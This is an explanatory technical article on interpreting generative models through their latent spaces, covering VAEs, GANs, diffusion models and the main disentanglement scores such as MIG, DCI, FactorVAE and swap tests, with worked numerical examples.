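# Interpreting generative models through their latent spaces: disentanglement scores, visualisation and interactive tools

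## Latent spaces and the questions asked about them

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new data of the same kind. For example, a model trained on photographs of faces produces faces. Many of these models start from a latent code, a list of numbers that the model turns into an output. Changing the numbers changes the output. All possible codes form the latent space. Each number in the code corresponds to one latent dimension, so a model with a ten-number code has a ten-dimensional latent space.

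Latent codes can be easier to interpret than raw data because they can be much shorter. A black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixel values, none of which means much alone, whereas a person can examine a code of ten numbers one at a time. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, describe the hope that generative models, which need no labels, could distil large amounts of raw scientific and medical data into a few meaningful axes. Those axes are useful only if researchers understand them, and ordinary training does not ensure that each number in a code stands for something a person would recognise.

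The approach assumes that data arise in two steps, which *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes. First, a few meaningful quantities take their values, such as which objects are in a scene and where they are. Those values then give rise to the thousands of pixels. A generative model imitates the second step. Whether it can also run that step backwards, from an image to its code, matters a good deal for interpreting it.

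### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder network maps an image to a code, and its decoder network maps a code to an image. The model also has a prior, a fixed probability distribution over codes. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, in which the latent dimensions are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Drawing a code from the prior and decoding it produces a new image.

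For each image $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every latent dimension $j$, which together define a distribution over codes. The training algorithm draws one code $z$ from this distribution, decodes it, compares the result with the original image and adjusts both networks. Each coordinate of the code is calculated as $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise from a standard Gaussian. Because $\varepsilon_j$ is the only random part, the algorithm can still calculate how a small change in $\mu_j$ or $\sigma_j$ would alter the result. When researchers need a single code for an image after training, they usually take the mean, as Locatello and colleagues note.

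The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two terms:

$$\ell(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's cloud of codes, $p(x|z)$ the decoder and $p(z)$ the prior. The first term is the reconstruction error. With the usual Gaussian decoder it amounts to the squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones, up to constants. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two coincide. For Gaussians it has a simple form:

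$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big)$$

The KL term is zero for a latent dimension with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for every image, but such a dimension carries no information about the image. Moving the mean to 2 while keeping $\sigma=1$ raises the term to 2. Keeping the mean at 0 but narrowing $\sigma$ to 0.1, which makes the code precise, raises it to about 1.8. The term therefore penalises the precise, well-separated codes that accurate reconstruction needs. It also keeps the codes in the region from which the prior draws, so that a new draw lands somewhere the decoder was trained on.

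The formula comes from a problem in statistics. Ideally one would train the model to give the data a high probability $p(x)$, but calculating that probability means summing over every possible code, which is not feasible. Kingma and Welling use the identity

$$\log p(x) = -\ell(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

in which $p(z|x)$ is the true distribution of codes that could have produced $x$. A KL divergence is never negative, so $-\ell(x)$ is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, known as the evidence lower bound or ELBO. As *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) points out, the leftover term measures two things at once: the encoder's error about the true codes, and the gap between the bound and the real log-probability.

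Kingma and Welling tried codes of 3 to 200 numbers on images of handwritten digits and found that longer codes did not lead to more overfitting, which they attribute to the regularising effect of the bound. An unused dimension adds no penalty to the bound, so someone interpreting a VAE with a 200-number code cannot assume that it uses all 200.

### Models without an encoder

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator that maps codes to images, as a decoder does, but no encoder. A second network, the discriminator, receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. In the ideal case, the generator reproduces the distribution of the data, and the discriminator's best output is one half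 for every image. The loss contains no reconstruction error because the generator does not start from an input image.

According to *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024), GAN codes most commonly have around 512 numbers, and a single latent space determines the image. This makes it easy to experiment by drawing a code, changing it and looking at the result. Existing photographs are harder to study because they have no code until someone searches for one that reproduces them, a procedure called GAN inversion. Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, report that codes found this way are rich in meaning but reproduce the photograph poorly. When they moved between the codes of two real faces in StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces, the images changed smoothly, but the first and last did not resemble the people in the photographs. Findings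 about a GAN's latent space therefore apply to the images that the GAN makes, and only loosely to outside photographs.

Diffusion models raise a more basic difficulty, which is to say what the code is. Training takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ shrinks towards 0 as the step $t$ grows, so later steps are noisier. A network predicts the noise in $x_t$, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, often up to 1,000. Each noisy image along the way is technically a latent variable, but it is as large as the final image (196,608 numbers for a 256 by 256 pixel colour image), and there is one for every step.

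The starting noise is one candidate for the code. In a variant called the Denoising Diffusion Implicit Model (DDIM), each denoising step is deterministic, so one can run the process backwards from an image to a particular starting noise. Preechakul and colleagues found that this noise reproduces the image very accurately but is nearly useless as a description of it. When they moved step by step between the starting noises of two faces, the images in between kept the overall composition and background colours but looked like neither person.

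*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses another candidate for the latent code, the activations at the denoising network's narrowest layer, collected over all steps. Preechakul and colleagues instead added an encoder that compresses the image into 512 numbers and supplies them to the denoising network at every step. To test what these numbers and the starting noise each control, they held the numbers fixed and redrew the noise. Only small details such as strands of hair and skin texture changed, whereas a different set of 512 numbers gave a different person. With the encoder added, the model can no longer generate images on its own, so they had to train a second diffusion model to supply new codes. The design remains in use, with *Combining audio control and style transfer using latent diffusion* (2024) describing its use for sound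 and *DiffUE* (2026) building on the same two-part code of numbers and noise to alter images so that other models cannot learn from them.

### Factors of variation

Researchers hope that the numbers in a compact code correspond to the factors of variation, the properties in which the data differ, but they need not. The standard illustration is dSprites, a synthetic dataset of 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white images, each showing one simple shape. Ross and colleagues list its five factors as shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. A program drew each image from chosen values of these factors, so researchers have the correct values for every image. Such factors are called ground-truth factors.

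In a disentangled code, each latent dimension responds to one factor. If the factors are horizontal position and size, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a shape at position 0.6 with size 0.2 might have the code (0.6, 0.2). Sliding the shape right by 0.1 changes only the first number. An entangled code might instead have position plus size as its first number and position minus size as its second. The same image then has the code (0.8, 0.4), and the same slide changes both numbers, to (0.9, 0.5). Raising only the first number, from 0.8 to 0.9, moves the shape to position 0.65 and increases its size to 0.25. Simple arithmetic still recovers both factors, but a person who changes one coordinate and watches the picture will struggle to name what that coordinate does.

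The aim of disentanglement is older than the VAE. Desjardins, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling*, explain it with faces. Pictures of two people with the same expression can differ greatly pixel by pixel, while two expressions on one face differ little, so differences in identity obscure differences in expression. They used a Boltzmann machine, an older type of generative model built from interacting on-off variables, in which groups of variables multiply one another to produce the image. Generating an image this way entangles the factors, and inferring the variables from the image separates them again. In one illustration, two groups of five variables jointly select among 25 small image patterns. One group could then encode an edge's orientation and the other its colour, each independently of the other.

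In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) made disentangling a general goal for the field and distinguished it from invariance, with which it is easily confused. A representation of a face that is invariant to expression leaves expression out, which helps with recognising people but makes the representation useless for recognising moods. Since nobody knows beforehand which factors a later task will need, they recommend separating as many as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. They left open how to turn that advice into a training objective.

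Part of their case was that factors tend to change independently. The dSprites dataset was built so that they do, but in photographs of people, grey hair and wrinkles tend to appear together, and it is not obvious whether a good code should give them one dimension or two. Locatello and colleagues observed in 2019 that the field still had no widely accepted formal definition of disentanglement, only the shared intuition that a change in one factor should change one part of the code. By then, most of the leading methods for learning such codes without labels were variants of the VAE.

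### What the coordinates mean, and where the behaviour came from

Suppose a VAE trained on faces has a latent dimension that seems to control smiling. One question is what that dimension means. Changing it may affect only the smile or also make the face look older, and it may work on some faces but not others. A separate question is which training photographs made the model behave as it does, for instance which ones account for its accurate reconstruction of a particular smiling face. Knowing what the dimension means does not identify those photographs, or vice versa.

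Kong and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders*, describe work on training examples and work on latent coordinates as complementary. For a classifier, the first kind of work identifies the training examples most responsible for a prediction. A generative model trained without labels makes no such prediction, so they look for the training examples that most raise the probability the model gives to a chosen example, or most lower its loss. A training example's influence is the change in the chosen example's loss when the model is trained without it. Measuring influence helps someone who suspects that a model has memorised its data or who has to delete some of that data. A scientist looking for the main axes of a dataset needs to know about the latent coordinates.

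Researchers have several ways to study what latent coordinates mean. Disentanglement scores measure how well latent dimensions match ground-truth factors, so they only work on data whose factors are already known. Visualisations can show the effect of a dimension directly, as in a latent traversal, a row of outputs made by changing one dimension in steps while holding the others fixed. Other visualisations plot the codes of many examples. Interactive tools redraw the output as the user moves controls such as sliders, so people can try combinations that were not drawn in advance.

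### Entropy and mutual information

Scoring a match between a dimension and a factor requires some measure of how much one reveals about the other. Information theory supplies it, starting from entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity before anyone has looked at it:

$$H(v) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

If the shapes in a dataset come in four equally common sizes, the entropy of size is 2 bits, so two yes-or-no questions are always enough to find a shape's size. If 97 per cent of the shapes have one size and the other three sizes share the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits, because guessing the most common size is nearly always right. *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML* (2021) shows that the VAE's loss, averaged over the data, is an upper bound on the entropy of the data, so no choice of code can push the loss below that entropy.

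Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty that disappears once the other quantity is known. For a latent dimension $z$ and a factor $v$,

$$I(z;v) = H(v) - H(v|z)$$

where $H(v|z)$ is the entropy of the factor that remains, on average, after reading the dimension. With the four equally common sizes, the possibilities look like this:

| What the latent dimension does | Entropy of size left (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
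|---|---|---|
| Takes a different value for each size | 0 | 2 |
| High for the two larger sizes, low for the two smaller | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but wrong for one image in five | 1.72 | 0.28 |
| High for the smallest and largest sizes, low for the middle two | 1 | 1 |
| Varies without regard to size | 2 | 0 |

The noisy dimension is correct four times out of five but loses almost three quarters of the information that its noiseless version carries. The dimension that is high at both extremes shows why researchers do not simply use correlation. When sizes are evenly spaced, its correlation with size is exactly zero, even though knowing its value rules out half of the possible sizes. Of the six disentanglement scores that Locatello and colleagues compared, two use mutual information and a third uses entropy.

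## How disentanglement is scored

All six scores start from the same two tables, each with one row per image. One holds the ground-truth factor values, and the other holds the encoder's code for each image. Each score summarises how the columns of one table relate to the columns of the other, without using the decoder.

*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) sorts disentanglement scores into three families. Intervention-based scores come from holding a factor fixed across a batch of images and recording which latent dimensions stay constant. Information-based scores estimate the mutual information between each dimension and each factor. Predictor-based scores come from training a model to predict the factors from the code and examining which dimensions the model relies on. Scores from the same family can measure different properties of a code.

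### Modularity, completeness and informativeness

A code is modular if each latent dimension encodes at most one factor. It is complete if each factor sits in a single dimension. It is informative if someone who has only the code can recover the factors. A code can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose the factors are horizontal position and size, with four possible values each:

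| Code | Modular | Complete | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, position again, size | Yes | No | Yes |
| A single number from 1 to 16, one for each combination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right half of the image, size | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| Position plus size, position minus size | No | No | Yes |

The names of these properties vary between papers. Eastwood and Williams, who proposed the three-part DCI score in 2018, use "disentanglement" for modularity alone, so a "DCI disentanglement" score measures only one of the three properties. Ridgeway and Mozer, also in 2018, called completeness "compactness" and informativeness "explicitness", and Carbonneau and colleagues follow them.

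Researchers mostly agree that modularity is desirable, but they disagree about completeness because some factors are hard to encode in one dimension. For example, if one number from 0 to 360 encodes a shape's rotation, 359 degrees and 1 degree are at opposite ends of the scale although the two images look almost the same. Encoding the angle as its sine and cosine removes this jump but uses two dimensions for one factor, which lowers completeness. Carbonneau and colleagues add that a factor such as facial expression is unlikely to fit on one dimension, and they cite Ridgeway and Mozer's argument that spare dimensions make a model easier to train.

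All the scores also assume that the factors are independent. In photographs of fruit, colour depends on the type of fruit. A dimension that tracks only the type therefore also carries information about colour, which lowers its modularity score even though the encoder has not mixed the two factors.

### Fixing a factor and watching the code

Higgins and colleagues proposed the BetaVAE score in 2017 together with the β-VAE, a variant of the VAE. Locatello and colleagues compute it as follows:

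1. Pick a factor at random, say size, and a random value for it. Draw two batches of 64 images that all have this size and vary in everything else.
2. Encode the images, pair them off across the two batches and take the absolute difference between the codes in each pair. Average the 64 differences. The result is one vector with a number for each latent dimension, and a dimension that encodes only size should have a number near zero.
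3. Label the vector "size". Repeat with other factors and values to collect 10,000 labelled vectors.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector, and measure its accuracy on 5,000 new vectors.

The accuracy is the score. A score of 1 means that the pattern of small differences always identifies the fixed factor. Random guessing scores $1/M$ for $M$ factors, or 0.2 for the five factors of dSprites, so Carbonneau and colleagues suggest rescaling the score so that guessing gives 0. On that scale, an accuracy of 0.6 on dSprites becomes 0.5.

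A linear classifier can identify a factor by elimination, which inflates the score. For example, a code might have a separate dimension for each dSprites factor except rotation, which it doesn't encode. When rotation is the fixed factor, all of these dimensions vary, and the classifier can learn to predict rotation from that pattern. The code then scores close to 1 even though it contains no information about rotation.

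Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score, from *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), closes that gap with a simpler classifier. In the version of Locatello and colleagues, the first step is to encode 10,000 random images, record the variance of each dimension and drop any dimension whose variance is below 0.05, since it barely responds to the images. The rest goes batch by batch:

1. Fix one random factor at a random value and draw 64 images.
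2. Compute each dimension's variance within the batch and divide it by that dimension's overall variance. Without the division, a dimension with a small numerical range would always look still.
3. Note which dimension has the smallest ratio, and which factor was fixed.
4. After 10,000 batches, assign each dimension to the factor with which it most often appeared. The score is the share of 5,000 new batches in which this assignment names the right factor.

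The code without rotation now scores about 0.8, because rotation is the fixed factor in a fifth of the batches. In those batches, the dimension that varies least encodes another factor, so the assignment is wrong.

*Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) presents the procedure as a table of counts, with factors along one side and dimensions along the other. Suppose factor A is fixed in 100 batches, and dimension 1 varies least in 90 of them and dimension 2 in the other 10. Factor B is then fixed in another 100 batches, and dimensions 2 and 3 each vary least in 50. The majority vote assigns dimension 1 to A and the other two to B, which is correct for 190 of the 200 batches and gives a score of 0.95. Splitting B evenly over two dimensions does not lower the score, because both are assigned to B, so the FactorVAE score does not measure completeness.

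Two other metrics modify this test. *Relevance Factor VAE* reverses it by fixing all factors but one and using the dimension with the largest variance to identify the free factor. The Interventional Robustness Score starts from images that share a target factor, changes the remaining factors and measures how far the dimensions assigned to the target move in the worst case.

Intervention-based scores do not assume a particular shape for the relation between a factor and a dimension, so a curved or discontinuous encoding does not lower a code's score. However, they require many images that share the value of one factor and differ in the others. A program that draws dSprites images can generate these, but a collection of photographs usually does not contain enough of them.

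### Measuring information between dimensions and factors

Chen and colleagues introduced the Mutual Information Gap, or MIG, in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). They wanted a score without a classifier, partly because the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores depend on settings that somebody has to choose. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) breaks the calculation into two steps. The first fills a table with the mutual information between every latent dimension and every factor. The second takes each factor in turn, finds the two dimensions that carry the most information about it, and divides the gap between them by the factor's entropy:

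$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{I(z_{*};v_i)-I(z_{\circ};v_i)}{H(v_i)}$$

Here $z_*$ is the most informative dimension for factor $v_i$ and $z_\circ$ is the second most informative. A factor contributes 1 to the MIG if one dimension determines it completely and no other dimension carries any information about it. It contributes 0 if the top two dimensions are equally informative or if the code contains no information about the factor.

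The gap makes the score depend on whether a single coordinate captures each factor. If a code's two dimensions are position plus size and position minus size, they are equally informative about each factor. MIG is therefore exactly 0, even though position and size can be fully recovered from the code.

To estimate the mutual information, Locatello and colleagues encode 10,000 images, sort the values of each dimension into 20 bins and count how often each bin $a$ occurs together with each factor value $b$:

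$$I(z;v)=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

MIG depends on the number of bins chosen. It also depends on whether it is computed from the encoder's mean for each image or from a code drawn at random around that mean. Chen and colleagues used random codes, whereas Locatello and colleagues used the mean. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both and finds lower values for the random codes, as expected from the added noise.

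Dividing by entropy puts all factors on one scale, but Do and Tran (2019) object in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* that this favours unbalanced factors. If 97 per cent of the shapes share one size, size has 0.24 bits of entropy, and a gap of 0.12 bits counts as much as a gap of 1 bit for a factor with 2 bits of entropy.

MIG is also blind to modularity. The single number from 1 to 16 determines both position and size, and no other dimension competes with it, so its MIG is 1. Researchers have proposed several remedies. The Modularity score of Ridgeway and Mozer uses the same table of mutual information but goes through it dimension by dimension. For dimension $z_j$, let $v_*$ be the factor about which it carries the most information:

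$$\mathrm{Modularity}_j = 1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq *} I(z_j;v_i)^2}{(M-1)\,I(z_j;v_*)^2}$$

The final score is the average over dimensions. A dimension that is informative about only one factor scores 1, and one that is equally informative about all of them scores 0. The number from 1 to 16 therefore scores 0. Because of the squares, a little information about other factors barely lowers the score. With two factors, a dimension that carries half as much information about the second factor as about the first still scores 0.75.

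MIG-sup also starts from each latent dimension. It divides the dimension's mutual information with each factor by that factor's entropy, then takes the gap between the two highest values. DCIMIG takes the same gap from the undivided mutual information and assigns it to the factor that shares the most information with the dimension. It then keeps the largest gap for each factor, adds these up and divides the sum by the total entropy of the factors.

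Do and Tran instead add a term to MIG itself. Their JEMMIG is $H(v,z_*)-I(z_*;v)+I(z_\circ;v)$, where $H(v,z_*)$ is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the factor and the dimension together. The expression is easier to read in an equivalent form:

$$\mathrm{JEMMIG}(v) = H(v|z_*) + H(z_*|v) + I(z_\circ;v)$$

The three terms are the uncertainty about the factor that remains after reading its most informative dimension, the variation in that dimension that the factor does not explain, and the information about the factor in the second most informative dimension. A lower score is better. MIG lacks the second term, which is large for the number from 1 to 16 because knowing the position still leaves four possible values.

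### Predicting the factors from the code

The Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2017, has the same form as MIG but measures prediction instead of information. A linear regression is fitted to predict each factor from each dimension alone, and its $R^2$ is the share of the factor's variance that it explains. The score is the difference between the highest and second-highest $R^2$ for each factor, averaged over factors. It is 1 if, for each factor, one dimension has an $R^2$ of 1 and every other dimension has an $R^2$ of 0.

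For a categorical factor, such as shape, a classifier's accuracy replaces $R^2$. The gap then cannot reach 1, because a classifier given an uninformative dimension can still be right some of the time by guessing. With three equally common shapes, guessing is right one third of the time, so the largest possible gap is two thirds.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The first step in calculating it is to train a predictor for each factor with the whole code as input. Each predictor then gives the importance $R_{ij}$ of every dimension $z_j$ for its factor $v_i$. In a linear model, the importance is the absolute value of the weight. In a model built from decision trees, which repeatedly split the data at a threshold on one dimension at a time, it reflects how much the splits on that dimension improve the prediction. Locatello and colleagues use gradient-boosted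 trees, a sequence of small trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it.

The disentanglement part treats the importances of one dimension as shares of a whole and computes their entropy:

$$D_j = 1+\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_{ij}\log_M p_{ij},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}R_{kj}}$$

If a dimension matters for only one factor, its share for that factor is 1 and its other shares are 0, so the entropy is 0 and $D_j=1$. If it matters equally for all $M$ factors, the entropy reaches its maximum, which is 1 because the logarithm is base $M$, so $D_j=0$. The overall score is an average of the $D_j$, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance in the table. An unused dimension therefore has little effect on the overall score, whereas the Modularity score weights all dimensions equally.

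Completeness is the same calculation in the other direction. The shares are now those of one factor over the $d$ dimensions:

$$C_i = 1+\sum_{j=1}^{d}q_{ij}\log_d q_{ij},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{d}R_{ik}}$$

The completeness of the code is the plain average of the $C_i$. Informativeness comes from the prediction error, which Carbonneau and colleagues convert to a score between 0 and 1. They scale every factor to the range from 0 to 1, where the squared difference between two unrelated random numbers averages 1/6. They therefore report $1-6\times$ the mean squared error and set negative values to zero. Ridgeway and Mozer instead measure informativeness by how well a logistic regression predicts each factor's value from the full code, so their measure counts only information that a simple model can use.

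### One code, several scores

The scores can differ widely on the same code. Take two factors, A and B, with 2 bits of entropy each, and a code with three dimensions that carry the following information:

| Dimension | Bits about A | Bits about B |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| $z_2$ | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| $z_3$ | 0.0 | 1.0 |

For factor A, the two highest mutual information scores among the dimensions differ by 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits, which is 0.6 of the factor's entropy. For B, dimensions 2 and 3 tie, so the gap is 0. The mutual information gap (MIG) is the average of the two normalised gaps, (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.30.

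To illustrate DCI disentanglement, we can use the values in the same table as importances, which would normally come from a trained predictor. Dimension 1 has a total of 1.8, split into shares of 0.89 and 0.11. The entropy of these shares is 0.50, so $D_1 = 1 - 0.50 = 0.50$. Dimension 2 has shares of 0.29 and 0.71, which give an entropy of 0.86 and $D_2 = 0.14$. Dimension 3 is important only for B, so $D_3 = 1$. With weights of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.24, the average is about 0.50.

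The other scores, worked out from the same table, are:

| Score | Looks for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | One clearly best dimension per factor | 0.30 |
| DCI completeness | Each factor concentrated in few dimensions | 0.35 |
| MIG-sup | One clearly best factor per dimension | 0.50 |
| DCI disentanglement | Each dimension concentrated on few factors | 0.50 |
| DCIMIG | Both in one number | 0.60 |
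| Modularity | Little leakage to other factors, squared | 0.94 |

MIG falls because B is spread evenly over two dimensions. DCI disentanglement doesn't penalise that split because it depends only on how far each dimension is tied to a single factor, and dimension 3 encodes only B. If dimension 3 is removed, dimension 2 has 0.8 bits more mutual information with B than any other dimension, and MIG rises to 0.50, while DCI disentanglement falls to 0.34 because the code has lost its cleanest dimension.

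Carbonneau and colleagues found the same contrast in a controlled test. They built codes by formula, without training a model, and one code contained every factor twice. For that code, MIG and SAP were both 0.0, while DCI disentanglement was 1.0. DCI completeness, with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) as the predictor, was 0.7 for two copies of each factor and 0.4 for four. The sine-and-cosine encoding of angles, which many applications prefer, also had a MIG of 0.0. MIG measures completeness, so a low value does not show that individual dimensions are hard to interpret.

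### Matching, capacity and scores without labels

Identifiability research studies when the data determine the latent factors uniquely, up to a stated class of transformations. Its usual score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. One computes the correlation between every factor and every latent dimension, pairs each factor with a dimension of its own so that the total absolute correlation is as large as possible, and takes the average over the pairs:

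$$\mathrm{MCC}=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|\mathrm{corr}(v_i,z_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

Here $\pi$ is the pairing. An MCC of 1 means the code reproduces every factor up to order, sign and scale. If the correlation is computed on ranks instead of values, any strictly increasing or decreasing relation gets a perfect score.

A code can have an MCC well above 0 even when every dimension mixes the factors. If position and size are independent and equally spread, and a code's two dimensions are position plus size and position minus size, each dimension has a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value with each factor. The code's MCC is therefore 0.71, although its MIG is 0. Because MCC measures correlation, it also misses the relationship between a factor and a dimension that is high at both of the factor's extremes.

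DCI's third part, informativeness, can give a poor representation a high score. Raw pixels, for example, contain all the information about a shape's position, so a large enough network can predict the position from them perfectly. *DCI-ES* (2022) therefore adds explicitness, which measures how powerful a predictor must be to use the representation. One trains predictors of increasing capacity and plots their loss against capacity. If the loss is already low for the simplest predictors, the representation is explicit. The paper also adds the size of the representation as a measure and proves connections between the framework and identifiability.

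*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) criticises the usual way of obtaining DCI's importances, which is to count splits in decision trees trained on all the latent dimensions at once. This makes the result sensitive to the trees' settings, especially when there are many dimensions. The paper proposes InfoMEC instead, which separately scores modularity (InfoM), explicitness (InfoE) and compactness (InfoC), listed here from most to least important. Each score lies between 0 and 1. InfoM and InfoC need only the mutual information between single factors and single dimensions, while InfoE uses deliberately simple predictors. For each dimension, InfoM uses the ratio of its largest normalised mutual information with any factor to the sum over all factors. In the worked example these ratios are 0.89, 0.71 and 1.

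Every score so far needs ground-truth factors, and a perfect result covers only those factors. Do and Tran point out that a dimension with perfect DCI scores may still carry information that the labels don't cover. For example, a dimension for hair colour could also respond to the lighting. They call a dimension $z$ fully interpretable with respect to a factor $v$ only when $I(z;v)=H(z)=H(v)$, which means that each determines the other.

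They also propose scores for data without labels. One of them, WSEPIN, measures how much information each dimension holds about the image that all the other dimensions together lack, then averages the results, giving more weight to the more informative dimensions. Two copies of the same dimension contribute nothing, because each makes the other redundant. Because such a score uses no labels, it cannot show that a dimension corresponds to a property a person would name.

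### The scores on diffusion, flow and sequence models

Most of these scores date from 2017 to 2019 and were designed for VAEs, but they apply to any model that assigns a list of numbers to each image. Researchers now use them on the encoders attached to newer generators. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) score diffusion autoencoders, which pair a diffusion model with an encoder. They train each model ten times from different random starts. One of their datasets, Shapes3D, contains synthetic pictures of an object in a room that vary in six factors (the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's shape, size and orientation). On this dataset, their method averages 0.99 on FactorVAE, 0.93 on DCI disentanglement and 0.35 on MIG.

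The definitions suggest that the last number is low because some factors occupy more than one dimension, even though each dimension responds mainly to one factor. That number alone would make the model look poor. On Cars3D, a dataset of rendered cars, the larger version of the model averages 1.00 on FactorVAE and 0.62 on DCI disentanglement. Completeness cannot explain that difference, because neither score measures it. The FactorVAE score requires only that the dimension that varies least when a factor is held fixed identifies that factor, and the same dimension may still respond to other factors.

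Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li (2026), in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, apply the FactorVAE and DCI scores to flow matching, in which a network learns the velocities that carry random starting points to finished images. The starting point is usually pure noise, but they make ten of its numbers a learned code. They use the factor labels only for scoring. Their better variant scores 0.98 on FactorVAE and 0.36 on DCI for Cars3D, and 0.96 and 0.83 for Shapes3D. They list a DCI of 0.36 on Cars3D for EncDiff, an earlier diffusion method, but Rasal and colleagues, who trained EncDiff themselves, obtained 0.21 or 0.26 depending on the model's size. Differences this large between papers may come from the set-up rather than the method.

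*GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies disentanglement scores outside image generation, to latent action models. These models infer a code for what changed between two consecutive video frames, so that robots can learn from videos without recorded motor commands. GDLAM's code has four groups of 32 numbers and scores 0.86 on Modularity, 0.68 on MIG and 0.88 on DCI, compared with 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60 for the best of five earlier models.

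The scoring uses seven known quantities, six for the movement of the robot's arm and one for its gripper, so Yang and colleagues' description of the scores as label-free applies only to training. They pool the information within each group before computing Modularity and treat each earlier model's code as a single group. A group that describes the whole action must respond to several of the seven quantities, so part of GDLAM's lead on Modularity comes from how they divided the codes.

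Sequences pose another problem because their codes also have a time dimension. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, average the code over time steps and then compute the three DCI scores on groups of dimensions. They do this for video, synthesised melodies and air-quality records from Beijing.

### Swap tests

The scores above start from images with known factors and examine their codes. A person exploring a generative model works in the opposite direction, changing the code and looking at the output. A swap test checks this direction by altering part of a code, decoding the result and using a classifier to detect which factors changed.

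In the simplest version, the latent code has a static part and a dynamic part. In a video of a person smiling, the person's identity is static and their expression is dynamic. The test encodes two videos, swaps their dynamic parts and decodes both. A classifier then checks whether each decoded video shows its original person with the other person's expression.

The multi-factor version, M-Swap, handles one factor at a time. Barami and colleagues test it, among other datasets, on Sprites, short animations of a cartoon character with nine movements and six options each for body, trousers, top and hair:

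1. Find the latent dimensions that belong to each factor. An automatic procedure does this, either by training a predictor for every factor or by swapping sets of dimensions and observing what changes in the output.
2. Freeze the dimensions for one factor, say hair, and replace those for all the other factors with values from other videos.
3. Decode the new code and let a classifier name every factor in the result.
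4. Compare its answers with the original video. If the dimensions are well separated, the classifier names the original hair every time. On the other factors it agrees with the original only by chance, about 11 per cent of the time for movement and 17 per cent for the rest.
5. Repeat for every factor. The final score averages how well the frozen factors survived and how close the others came to chance.

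A related test, M-GSample, samples the unfrozen factors from the model instead of taking them from real videos, so it also covers codes that no training example produced. Consistency tests for video check whether a swapped static factor, such as hair colour, stays the same from frame to frame.

Swap tests and DCI can rank models differently. Of the six models that Barami and colleagues compared, SKD came second on M-Swap, with an average of 0.69, and last on DCI modularity, with 0.14. The two averages cover different datasets, because they left the time series out of the swap tests, since swapping the month in a weather record has no clear meaning. The M-Swap scores are also close, with all but the best model between 0.66 and 0.69. Even so, the reversal is large enough that neither score can replace the other.

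A swap test depends on the accuracy of its classifier. Barami and colleagues replaced the usual trained classifiers with a vision-language model, a general model that can answer questions about images, so that the test could run on unlabelled videos. On 100 samples from a collection of interview clips, the vision-language model's labels matched human annotations for sex in every case, background colour in 92 per cent, hair colour in 84 per cent and shirt colour in 63 per cent. At that error rate, even a perfect generative model would appear to get shirt colour wrong in about a third of its swaps. But on two synthetic datasets with clear-cut factors, the automatic evaluation ranked the generative models almost exactly as the label-based evaluation did.

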